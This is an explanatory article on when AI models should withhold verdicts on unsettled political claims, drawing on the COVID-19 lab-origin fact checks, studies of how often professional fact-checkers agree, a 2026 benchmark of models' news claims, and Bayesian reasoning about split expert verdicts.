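# Calibrated abstention by AI models on political claims that cannot yet be settled

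## What makes a political claim unsettled

People ask AI models whether political claims are true, but some of those claims cannot be settled yet. Calibrated abstention is one way to handle them. The model declines to call a claim true or false when the evidence is too weak, and any confidence it does express matches how often such claims turn out to be true. The idea draws on journalists' fact-checking and the statistics of forecasting. Fact-checkers faced the problem before AI models did, and one verdict they withdrew illustrates most of the difficulties.

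### The laboratory-origin case

On 15 September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left Hong Kong for the United States, told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the virus behind COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day the American fact-checking site PolitiFact gave the claim its worst rating, "Pants on Fire". Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, argued that the genome ruled out manipulation because an altered virus would carry signs of the alteration and scientists had found none. On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact's editors withdrew the rating, explaining that more people now disputed some of their sources' assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. They removed the check from their database pending a review and described the claim as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". The archived page includes the editors' note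 but no new rating.

The phrase "rules out" was too strong, though the withdrawal did not mean that Yan was right. Only one of Funke's sources was that definite, a group of biologists who wrote in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020 that their analyses "clearly show" the virus was not made in a laboratory. The officials Funke quoted were more careful. A spokeswoman for the World Health Organization (WHO) called an animal origin "probable, likely", and Anthony Fauci, a senior US infectious-disease official, said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation. The argument that the genome showed no signs of engineering also had a gap. US analysts pointed out in the Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which covers information through August 2021, that a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had shown in a 2017 dissertation that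 a standard cloning technique left no trace in similar coronaviruses.

PolitiFact rated Yan's claim that people had made the virus. Funke wrote that the evidence did not rule out a separate possibility, that a virus researchers were studying had escaped by accident. Later retellings merged the two. For example, a commentary from Poynter (2021), the institute that owns PolitiFact, treated the rating as a dismissal of the laboratory-leak theory in general.

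The evidence still leans against the claim that SARS-CoV-2 was engineered. In 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus probably was not engineered, and two thought the evidence insufficient either way. In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023) reported that almost all the agencies judged it was not engineered.

The agencies have stayed split on the broader question of an accident. In 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an animal, one favoured a laboratory incident, and analysts at three were undecided. In 2023 the count for natural exposure was the same, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA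 now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*).

In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), an international advisory group found that most of the available scientific evidence supports spread from animals, though it could not conclude when, where or how this happened. It could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received much of the information it needed. It found no scientific evidence for deliberate manipulation that natural mutation and recombination could not explain equally well.

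Some officials have gone beyond this evidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) web page presents a leak as the pandemic's "true origins", and in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, treated one as established fact in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed the documents Gabbard released with it and concluded in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026) that they do not establish that the research in question caused the pandemic, and the origin remains uncertain. So neither PolitiFact's claim from 2020 nor the related, better-supported claim has an agreed verdict yet.

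### Four reasons a verdict may be missing

The origin of COVID-19 is unsettled because the decisive evidence has not appeared. The Intelligence Community said that evidence would be either the particular route by which an animal infected a person or proof that a Wuhan laboratory was handling the virus or a very close ancestor before the outbreak. WHO (2025) had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about laboratory work and safety there, but China had not shared them. Claims like this can be settled at any time, but they can also stay open for good, because infected animals may be slaughtered before anyone tests them. Nobody ever found the animal source of some past outbreaks.

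A claim is resolved when evidence or an agreed procedure settles it. Claims about the future are the easiest to plan for, because they often come with a date. Nobody can know in June whether a governor will win re-election in November, but the certified count will settle it. Even a claim with a date needs precise terms. To settle "Unemployment will fall below 4% by December", someone has to name the statistic and choose between the first published figure and the later revision.

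Some political claims are unsettled because their wording is vague, and waiting doesn't help. "Most states have made it harder to vote" could mean 26 states or 40, and "harder" could cover a new identity check or a shorter period of early voting. Once somebody picks a reading, the claim may be checkable right away. Even a fairly exact word can lead to disagreement. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* gives the example of a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll at issue, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the statement "mostly true" and later "half true". Brooks Jackson, a former director of FactCheck.org, would have called it false, while adding that conservatives were the largest of the three groups. They were using the same poll but differed over whether to judge the word "majority" or the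 point behind it.

Other claims are unsettled because people disagree about values. Neither data nor later events can settle whether the government spends too much on foreign aid. PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column decline to check opinions for this reason. But such claims usually rest on factual ones, such as how much the government spends and what the money achieved, which a model can address separately.

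Many political claims combine these problems. "The new tariff will hurt most families" is about the future, leaves "hurt" undefined, and may imply a judgement about who ought to bear the cost. A model that treats the whole claim as unknowable overlooks the parts that later evidence will settle.

### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

PolitiFact's writers and editors choose a claim by asking whether it rests on something verifiable, whether it is significant, whether it may mislead, whether others will repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it is true. The writer asks the speaker for evidence, then consults news archives, official data and experts who will speak on the record. The writer then drafts an article with a recommended rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides the rating.

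Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that two of three panelists must agree and that the panel usually reaches unanimity. Meetings often last 10 to 15 minutes, though some have run for hours. In one case the editors had to replace a panelist who could not decide. (Agreement inside one newsroom is a different thing from agreement between organisations, which researchers have measured separately.)

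Ballotpedia describes two rating scales, as they stood in the mid-2010s:

| Scale | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter | True | Accurate, with nothing important missing |
| | Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification |
| | Half True | Partly accurate; omits important details or context |
| | Mostly False | Some truth, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
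| | False | Inaccurate |
| | Pants on Fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous |
| *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker | Geppetto check mark | True |
| | One Pinocchio | Some shading of the facts, no outright falsehood |
| | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations |
| | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradiction |
| | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |
| | Scales of justice | Too hard to verify, or needs more time or data |

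None of PolitiFact's six ratings corresponds to the last row. This may be part of why the editors took the Yan check down in 2021 instead of re-rating it, since no rating fits a claim that is "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". Researchers who build datasets of claims usually add a "not enough information" category for claims that the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts.

PolitiFact's principles place the burden of proof on the speaker. That is a reasonable rule for holding politicians to account, but it allows a claim to be rated "False" either because evidence contradicts it or because the speaker offered no evidence. A model trained on these ratings could learn to call unsupported claims false.

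Under another of the principles, PolitiFact bases its rulings on the information available when it makes them. Each ruling can therefore be called an as-of label, meaning the verdict supported by the evidence available on a stated date. An as-of label may be "not enough information". The final label is the verdict on a claim after it has resolved. PolitiFact has published two as-of verdicts, eight months apart, on the claim that the virus was man-made, and the claim still has no final label.

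### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model whether the COVID-19 virus came out of a laboratory. Among the answers that stop short of a yes or no are these:

- "The public evidence doesn't support a verdict. Nobody has identified the animal source, and investigators have not seen the laboratory records they asked for." This is abstention: declining to say that a claim is true or false because the grounds for a verdict are too weak.
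- "I don't discuss the origins of COVID-19." This is refusal: declining to discuss a subject because of a rule about the subject, whatever the evidence.
- "It probably came from an animal, though a leak is possible." This is hedged wording. It leans one way without committing to a number.
- "I put the chance of a laboratory origin at 30%." This is a stated probability (the figure is invented).

If China released laboratory records tomorrow that settled the origin of COVID-19, a model that had abstained for lack of evidence would no longer have grounds to do so, but a model that refuses to answer would still refuse. Abstention and refusal can look much the same to a user in a hurry, which is a reason for a model to say what evidence is missing.

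Hedged wording is the most natural of the four and the hardest to check afterwards, because "probably" might mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. The Intelligence Community used two hedges when it judged "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not engineered; the first describes the strength of the evidence and the second the likelihood. Hedges are also easily lost when a claim is repeated. After the CIA shifted towards a lab origin with low confidence in 2025, the *Daily Mail* ran the headline "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which the fact-checker Science Feedback rated misleading.

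It is easier to hold someone accountable for a probability. A model that abstains from calling a claim true or false can still give a probability, such as 30%, that it is true.

### Calibration in ten claims

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Suppose a model gives five claims a probability of 80% each and five others 40% each. If all ten are later settled, and four of the first five and two of the second five turn out to be true, the model was calibrated on these claims. If only two of the first five had been true, it would have been overconfident about that group.

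A second model that gave all ten claims a probability of 60% would also be calibrated, because six of the ten came true. Its answers would be much less useful, because they wouldn't show a reader which claims were likelier. Calibration is worth having, but a model can achieve it with very little information about any particular claim.

Ten claims are also far too few for a test. If each of five claims independently has an 80% chance of being true, the probability that exactly four are true is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 41%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would see a different number more often than not. A single claim is even weaker evidence. If a model gave a 30% chance that the virus came from a laboratory and investigators traced it to one next year, that alone would not show that 30% had been a bad estimate. Only resolved claims can be counted, which excludes disputes about values,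 and also excludes vague claims until someone specifies what they mean.

### Whose ignorance, and which error

A model may not know something that is on the public record. For example, a model whose training data ends in 2024 will not know that in January 2025 the CIA changed its position on the origin of COVID-19, but it could find this with a search. A search will not identify the first human infection, because nobody has publicly established it. These two gaps can be hard to tell apart during a conversation. The model should look up what is on the public record, or say that its information may be out of date, but it should report that a question is open when nobody has publicly established the answer.

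In the COVID-19 origin case, there may also be relevant evidence that isn't public. Chinese authorities may hold staff health records and laboratory documents that would help to settle the matter, and WHO has asked for them several times. An as-of label depends on the evidence that the person or model judging the claim could have obtained on the label's date, so the existence of closed records doesn't make it wrong for someone without access to them to abstain.

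One way a model can err is by giving a verdict too soon, as PolitiFact did when it treated manipulation as excluded and Gabbard did when she treated a leak as proven. This error should be judged against the as-of label rather than the final one, because judging early verdicts by the outcome alone rewards lucky guesses. If conclusive evidence of an animal origin came out tomorrow, PolitiFact's 2020 rating would match the truth, but "rules out" would still have been more than the evidence supported in September 2020.

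The other error is to withhold a verdict without cause. Someone might ask whether the CIA has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The agency is on record as leaning towards a laboratory origin with low confidence, so the claim that it has established one is false, and a model has enough evidence to say so. A cautious model that replies only that the virus's origins are disputed has not answered the question. Uncertainty about where the virus came from does not make every claim on the subject uncertain. How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm each error would do.

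## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Developers who train or test a model on fact-checkers' ratings need to know how often fact-checkers agree. Published agreement rates range from 64% to 100% of the claims that more than one fact-checker rated. Much of that spread comes from how researchers decided which claims were the same and which ratings matched, so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how each team calculated them.

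### Allowing for chance

If two fact-checkers rate nearly everything false, they will agree most of the time even if neither has read the claims. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Suppose checkers A and B rate the same 100 claims (the figures are invented):

| | B says true | B says false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says true | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says false | 10 | 60 | 70 |
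| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims, so their observed agreement is 0.80. To see how much of that chance would produce, imagine that each checker kept the same number of trues and falses but assigned them at random. Both would say "true" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of claims and "false" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

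κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. If A and B still agreed on 80 claims but each rated only 15 of the 100 true, chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa would fall to 0.22. Real ratings can be this lopsided. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of those at the fact-checking site Snopes, ended in a rating of True or Mostly True.

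Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters, corrected for chance. It averages the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict on each claim, then compares that average with the agreement expected by chance from the overall mix of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It still works when some raters skipped some claims, and on an ordered scale it can treat "True" against "Mostly True" as a smaller disagreement than "True" against "False".

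There is no agreed minimum acceptable value for these statistics. Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones, while on a widely used verbal scale 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement. Some studies instead report a correlation, which measures whether two raters put claims in a similar order. If one checker always rates claims one step more harshly than another, their ratings can correlate perfectly without ever matching.

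### Merging the ratings

The highest agreement figures come from campaign advertising. Michelle Amazeen, a mass communications scholar, compared fact checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns and found them highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports agreement among FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in the same two campaigns. In 2012, all three checked 17 of the same claims and agreed on every one, and pairs of them agreed on 95% to 100% of another 80 claims. In 2008, agreement was 98% to 100% on 53 claims.

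Amazeen counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict. She told Poynter (2017) that she did so because her earlier work had found little correspondence between the two rating scales. For example, One Pinocchio on one scale did not consistently mean Mostly True on the other. Her result therefore shows that the organisations agreed on whether a claim was inaccurate, but it does not show whether they agreed on how inaccurate it was. Chance agreement may also have been high if nearly every claim they chose to check had something wrong with it.

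Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, merged the ratings differently and found much less agreement. In a 2017 working paper, she compared about 70 pairs of checks by PolitiFact and the Fact Checker on presidential and vice-presidential candidates. She converted both scales to five points, then split the ratings into two groups. The first contained PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True and the Fact Checker's Geppetto check mark, One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios, and the second contained all harsher ratings. By this count, 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered far too low for social science.

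Poynter, which has a stake because it owns PolitiFact, pointed out that no claim in Lim's tables had the best rating from one organisation and either of the two worst from the other. Opposite verdicts appeared only when she split each scale in half, because neighbouring ratings could then fall on different sides. In four cases, PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False and the Fact Checker gave it Two Pinocchios. In three more, PolitiFact rated it Half True and the Fact Checker gave it Three Pinocchios.

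Glenn Kessler, who ran the Fact Checker, told Poynter that the study failed to capture the "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor, thought the study's matching of the two rating scales was "overly rigid". In her view, One Pinocchio could mean Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios could mean Half True or Mostly False. Both described ratings as a summary or a way into the article, which contains the real analysis.

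These replies answer the charge that the two organisations contradict each other, but with a concession that limits the ratings' use as data. If Two Pinocchios can mean either Half True or Mostly False, nobody can convert one scale into the other, and a rating near the middle is weak evidence of which side of the line between true and false a claim falls on.

The published version, Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), drew a more limited conclusion. PolitiFact and the Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less around Half True and Mostly False. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, 77 statements appeared in both PolitiFact's 1,178 checks and the Fact Checker's 325. The ratings were the same for 49 of these statements (64%) and close for another 22, so 92% were the same or close. Lim attributed part of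 the disagreement to politicians who deliberately choose ambiguous wording.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) later compared the same two organisations in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, using statements Donald Trump made as president. For the 109 statements that both had rated, the correlation between the scales was 0.45. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on claims PolitiFact called Pants on Fire, but the same weakness appeared for Half True claims, where the number of Pinocchios looked random. For example, The Fact Checker gave Four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards on environmental protection, while PolitiFact called it Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State. Such large gaps were rare, and only six pairs of ratings differed by two categories.

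The correlation probably understates how closely the two scales agree. The *Post*'s database held only statements with two or more Pinocchios, and the researchers left out those PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True. The comparison therefore covers only the lower part of each scale, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

Markowitz and colleagues looked for outright conflicts by searching the *Post*'s list for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. They found one of the 64 on the list. This is decent evidence of agreement, since the *Post* had logged about three-quarters of the statements that PolitiFact faulted. However, the search could have missed a few conflicts because it required a verbatim match.

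The four researchers also checked ten of the statements themselves, without consulting any published fact checks. They were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, all four believed the statement was false, but one thought the evidence was too ambiguous to justify saying so.

### Matching the claims

Researchers can compare two fact-checkers' verdicts only on claims that both checked, and there are few of these. The 77 statements that both outlets checked in Lim's study made up 24% of the Fact Checker's output but only 7% of PolitiFact's. Markowitz and colleagues found far more overlap, with 77% of 513 PolitiFact checks also in the *Post*'s database. The overlap was larger because the *Post* had tried to log everything false or misleading that Trump said, and had reached 30,573 entries. When Markowitz and colleagues drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random, FactCheck.org had covered 21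 of them and Snopes eight. None of those verdicts conflicted on whether the statement was true.

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), a much larger collection, contains 118,112 English-language fact checks that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. More than one organisation checked 2,977 (2.6%) of the 113,762 distinct claims. These 2,977 claims are unlikely to be typical, since at least two organisations thought each one worth checking.

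Altuncu and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts on those 2,977 claims agreed, and calculating it from their data would require care. A program matched the claims, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The organisations also use very different rating systems, so the researchers converted every verdict to one of six standard ratings, including "unverifiable". A classifier with about 85% accuracy did this for roughly four in ten checks, and its mistakes would look like disagreements between fact-checkers.

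Lee and colleagues show how much the matching matters. They compared Snopes with PolitiFact from January 2016 to August 2022, using a program that paired claims with similar wording. Of Snopes's 11,639 checks, 749 had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 of these (69.6%) and different for 228 (30.4%). Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, only raised agreement to 74.2%. The researchers then read the 228 pairs and sorted them by cause:

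| Cause of the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes can call something Miscaptioned, Satire or a Scam |
| The checkers focused on different things | 59 | Both found that Congress had not voted itself a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes said False; PolitiFact said Mostly False because office budgets had gone up |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 | Snopes rated it True that five people died in the Capitol riot. PolitiFact rated it False that only one did |
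| Snopes said Unproven and PolitiFact said False | 13 | Whether the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 | Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. The checkers disagreed over whether he meant immigrants |

The paper's headline result, shown in the last row, is a single conflict among 749 claims. This result depends on treating every other difference as harmless, which is clearly right for the 57 mismatched pairs because they should not count either way. Without those pairs, the two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of 692 claims, or 75%. Counting differences of scale as agreement raises the figure to 89%, and counting differences of focus as well raises it to 98%.

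Which of these figures to use depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to know whether Congress raised its own pay gets the same answer from both organisations, but a model trained to predict the exact rating gets two different labels for one claim. All three figures may also be a little high, because the researchers read only the pairs with different ratings. Some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings may be mismatched too, since two unrelated claims will often both be false.

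The 13 pairs in the fourth row are the most relevant to abstention, because one organisation withheld a verdict and the other gave one. Snopes rated the DMX claim Unproven on 9 April 2021. PolitiFact rated it False three days later, in an article that cited Snopes and noted that the claim had been unproven. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences in this group to timing. PolitiFact's rules may also have contributed, since it has no rating for unproven claims and puts the burden of proof on the speaker.

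There is less evidence from outside the United States. Altuncu and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Lelo, who examined 600 checks from five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election. Of these, 142 overlapped with another organisation's checks, and the verdicts agreed in 97 cases (68%). This is close to the rate of identical ratings that Lee and colleagues found before any adjustment.

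*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Fact Checker by topic instead of by matched sentences. It examined what the three sites had published on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions they asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism.

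Comparing fact-checking sites by topic can reveal differences in which claims they choose to check, which matching claims one by one misses. Because of these choices, people who read different sites may get different pictures of the national debt. But two sites can both be right while answering different questions, so a difference in how they cover a topic is weaker evidence of error than a conflict over a single claim.

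### Separate ratings of the same articles

Fact-checkers may agree less often than their published fact checks suggest. A newsroom can drop a claim it cannot settle, and it can read its competitors' verdicts before publishing its own, as PolitiFact did with DMX. Two research teams avoided both problems by hiring professionals and giving them the same news articles to rate.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking because they were spreading widely, looked likely to be false, or dealt with civic or health topics. Three experienced freelance fact-checkers researched each article. After a trial round of 20 articles, with feedback and some discussion, they worked without talking to each other. All three gave the same categorical rating to 49.3% of the articles, two of the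 three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%.

Fleiss' kappa for these ratings was 0.38. All three checkers gave the same rating to 49.3% of articles, and exactly two agreed on another 42.0%. When only two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the average pair gave the same rating to 49.3% + 42.0%/3, or about 63% of articles. A kappa of 0.38 implies that the average pair would have agreed on about 41% by chance.

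The checkers also scored accuracy on several numerical scales, and the average correlation between two checkers' combined scores was 0.62. It was lower for the 109 political articles (0.56) than for the 98 others (0.69). When the researchers discussed the trial round with the checkers, they found reasoned disagreements rather than misunderstandings, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the differences. In a separate panel of four journalists who rated the same articles, the average correlation was similar (0.67). The two panels' average scores correlated at 0.81, so the panels agreed with each other more closely than individual raters did.

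Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, studied a situation closer to that of a model that has to answer before the evidence is available. Professional fact-checkers from national media organisations rated popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites within about two days of publication, usually before any organisation had published a check. Most articles went to five checkers, who could each rate the central claim as true, rate it as false or misleading, or say that they could not determine which.

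Fleiss' kappa across all the articles was 0.42. In one batch of 155 articles, the most common answer was "true" for 102, "false or misleading" for 37 and "could not determine" for 16. Abstention was therefore the professionals' most common answer for about one in ten of these fresh news articles. Individual checkers may have abstained more often, because this figure counts only the articles where abstention was the most common answer.

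These kappas indicate less agreement than "one conflict in 749", but the tasks were different. Allen and colleagues asked about whole articles, which can contain several claims, and their categories separated "misleading" from "false". Both teams also collected ratings from individual checkers, who did not meet to settle their differences as PolitiFact's editors do before they publish a rating.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

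Some political scientists doubt that fact-checkers' ratings can be objective at all. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They thought both practices assumed that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate.

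In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Amazeen replied that the critics' sample included outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, so they had repeated the selection problem they complained of. She also pointed to how often the established organisations agree. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that agreement does not establish accuracy, because shared political biases could produce it just as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

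Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't show that fact-checkers are correct, since those who consult the same experts and read each other's articles could all make the same mistake. But that possibility isn't evidence that they do, and shared bias doesn't explain well why they agree so much more about blatant falsehoods than about half-truths. The objection to rating predictions also seems right. A prediction that has not resolved should be labeled "not enough information" as of a stated date, unless the evidence already establishes whether it will come true.

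Disagreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the checkers can be. In the best case for the ratings that Allen and colleagues collected, all three checkers were right whenever they agreed, the majority was right whenever they split two to one, and one checker was right whenever all three differed. The average checker would then have been right about 49.3% + (2/3 × 42.0%) + (1/3 × 8.7%), or 80%, of the articles. A model that matched one checker's ratings perfectly could therefore still be wrong about a fifth of the time or more. This calculation assumes that every article has only one correct rating, which Uscinski and Butler question.

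### Experts judging the claims that models make

The studies above concern claims by politicians and journalists. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts agree about claims that AI models make when answering questions about politics and the news. The NewsBench test, from Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has 3,135 prompts. Nearly half come from real online discussions, experts wrote about a quarter, and the rest are synthetic. About a third concern current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 prompts each month.

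Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former or serving government leaders set the standards. Specialists then applied these standards to models' responses, working separately, and a senior expert decided the cases where they disagreed. Forum AI used the resulting labels to tune AI judges that can grade responses in bulk. Before that, Wilde and colleagues measured how well the human experts agreed on test items that had played no part in developing the standards:

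| What the experts judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source that a response cites | 0.83 |
| Whether a response is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a source is under state control | 0.69 |
| Which way a response leans politically | 0.65 |
| Whether the evidence supports a claim | 0.39 |

The experts agreed much more about neutrality (95% interval 0.60 to 0.83) than about factual claims (0.26 to 0.51), a gap too large to attribute to sampling error. One likely reason is that the neutrality judges followed a flowchart with named rules and worked examples, which settles many hard cases in advance. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but others could still object to the rules, as Wilde and colleagues acknowledge.

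The low alpha for claims is also compatible with frequent agreement. About 20% of the roughly 300 test claims were unsupported. If each expert marked about a fifth of all the claims false, chance agreement would be 68%, and an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to raw agreement of around 80%.

The experts' recorded reasoning shows that when they disagreed, they usually saw the facts the same way but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who had found the same statements by the same governments could still disagree about whether these amounted to "most". The two Trump statements on which one of the four researchers held back are similar, which suggests that much expert disagreement is about how strict the standard for a verdict should be.

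The AI judge for claims was stricter than the experts and often marked a claim false when they had accepted it. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them, either the judge was right or the case was meaningfully ambiguous. The experts had therefore sometimes been too generous. For example, they had accepted a model's claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

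That judge graded four models available in May 2026. It marked no claims false in 91% of responses from GPT-5.5, 75% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% from Grok 4.3. Part of the gap reflects length, since a response with more claims has more chances to include a false one. Responses averaged 19 claims for Grok, 17 for Claude, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini. Length does not explain all of the gap, because the average share of claims marked false also differed, from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.3% for Claude.

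The biggest limitation of NewsBench for studying abstention is its rule for unclear cases. The experts gave as-of labels, judging each claim by the information available when the model wrote its response. But they could only choose "true" or "false", with no option for "not enough information". They were to mark a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted it and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous or experts legitimately disagreed about it.

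If one model states flatly that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident and another that it came from an infected animal, this rule would count both claims as true, because the public evidence doesn't clearly contradict either. A third model that declined to choose would also pass, but would score no higher. PolitiFact's burden-of-proof rule instead favors rating such claims False. A developer who combined the two sets of labels could teach a model that the same kind of unsettled claim is true in some cases and false in others.

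## What expert disagreement should do to a model's confidence

If two fact-checkers call a claim true and a third calls it false, that split might justify 85% confidence in the claim or only 50%, depending on how the checkers reached their verdicts. They may also have understood the claim differently, in which case their split might not be evidence about the facts.

### Disagreement about facts and about wording

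Fact-checkers disagreed about a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative, but none of them doubted the poll behind it. A model that turned their split verdict into "50% likely to be true" would wrongly suggest that more evidence could settle the matter. The model should instead say that conservatives were the largest group but not a majority, which answers both versions of the question.

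*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a purer example. A hundred people read that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom" and judged the statement "The woman is sewing". Thirty-five called it definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither. They probably disagreed about whether working at a loom counts as sewing, and learning more about the woman would not change that.

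Other disagreements are about strictness. In *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two people read 100 replies by Grok, the AI model on the social network X, and recorded whether Grok had judged a post true, false or mixed, or had declined to judge. They agreed on 99% of the 72 replies that both coded as either true or false, but on only 84% across all four categories, mostly because they drew the line around "mixed" in different places.

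Rewriting the claim in exact terms and asking the checkers again can show whether they disagree about the wording or the facts. If "most states" becomes "at least 26 states" and the split disappears, the checkers never disagreed about the facts. If one of them still thinks the state records are unreliable, the disagreement is factual, and the model should be less sure. Forecasts are an exception. If a named judge will later settle a vaguely worded claim, the model has to estimate which reading the judge will choose and include that uncertainty in its probability.

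### Three checkers and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose each of three checkers is right 85% of the time, on true and false claims alike, and the odds start even, at 1. A verdict of "true" is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It therefore multiplies the odds by 5.67, and a verdict of "false" divides them by 5.67. With two verdicts of "true" and one of "false", the odds are

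1 × 5.67 × 5.67 ÷ 5.67 = 5.67

which is a probability of 5.67/6.67, or 85%. The dissenter cancels one of the other two, and the model is as confident as it would be with a single checker.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the checkers' errors are independent, meaning that one checker's mistake on a claim does not make another's more likely. If the two who agree both relied on the same economist, the second verdict adds no information. The model then has one source on each side, so the odds return to 1 and the probability is 50%. Partial overlap gives a probability in between, about 62% if the second checker copies the first checker half the time and otherwise works alone.

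Shared sources also make unanimous verdicts look stronger than they are. Three independent verdicts of "true" justify 99.5% confidence, but three articles that rest on one source justify only 85%. This mistake is easy to miss because no dissenter draws attention to it. PolitiFact's check of the claim about DMX's vaccination cited Snopes, so a model should not treat the two as separate investigations. The same applies to the US agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19, to the extent that the agencies were reading the same intelligence. A model can look for overlap because published checks usually name their sources, but citations will not reveal an assumption that all the checkers share.

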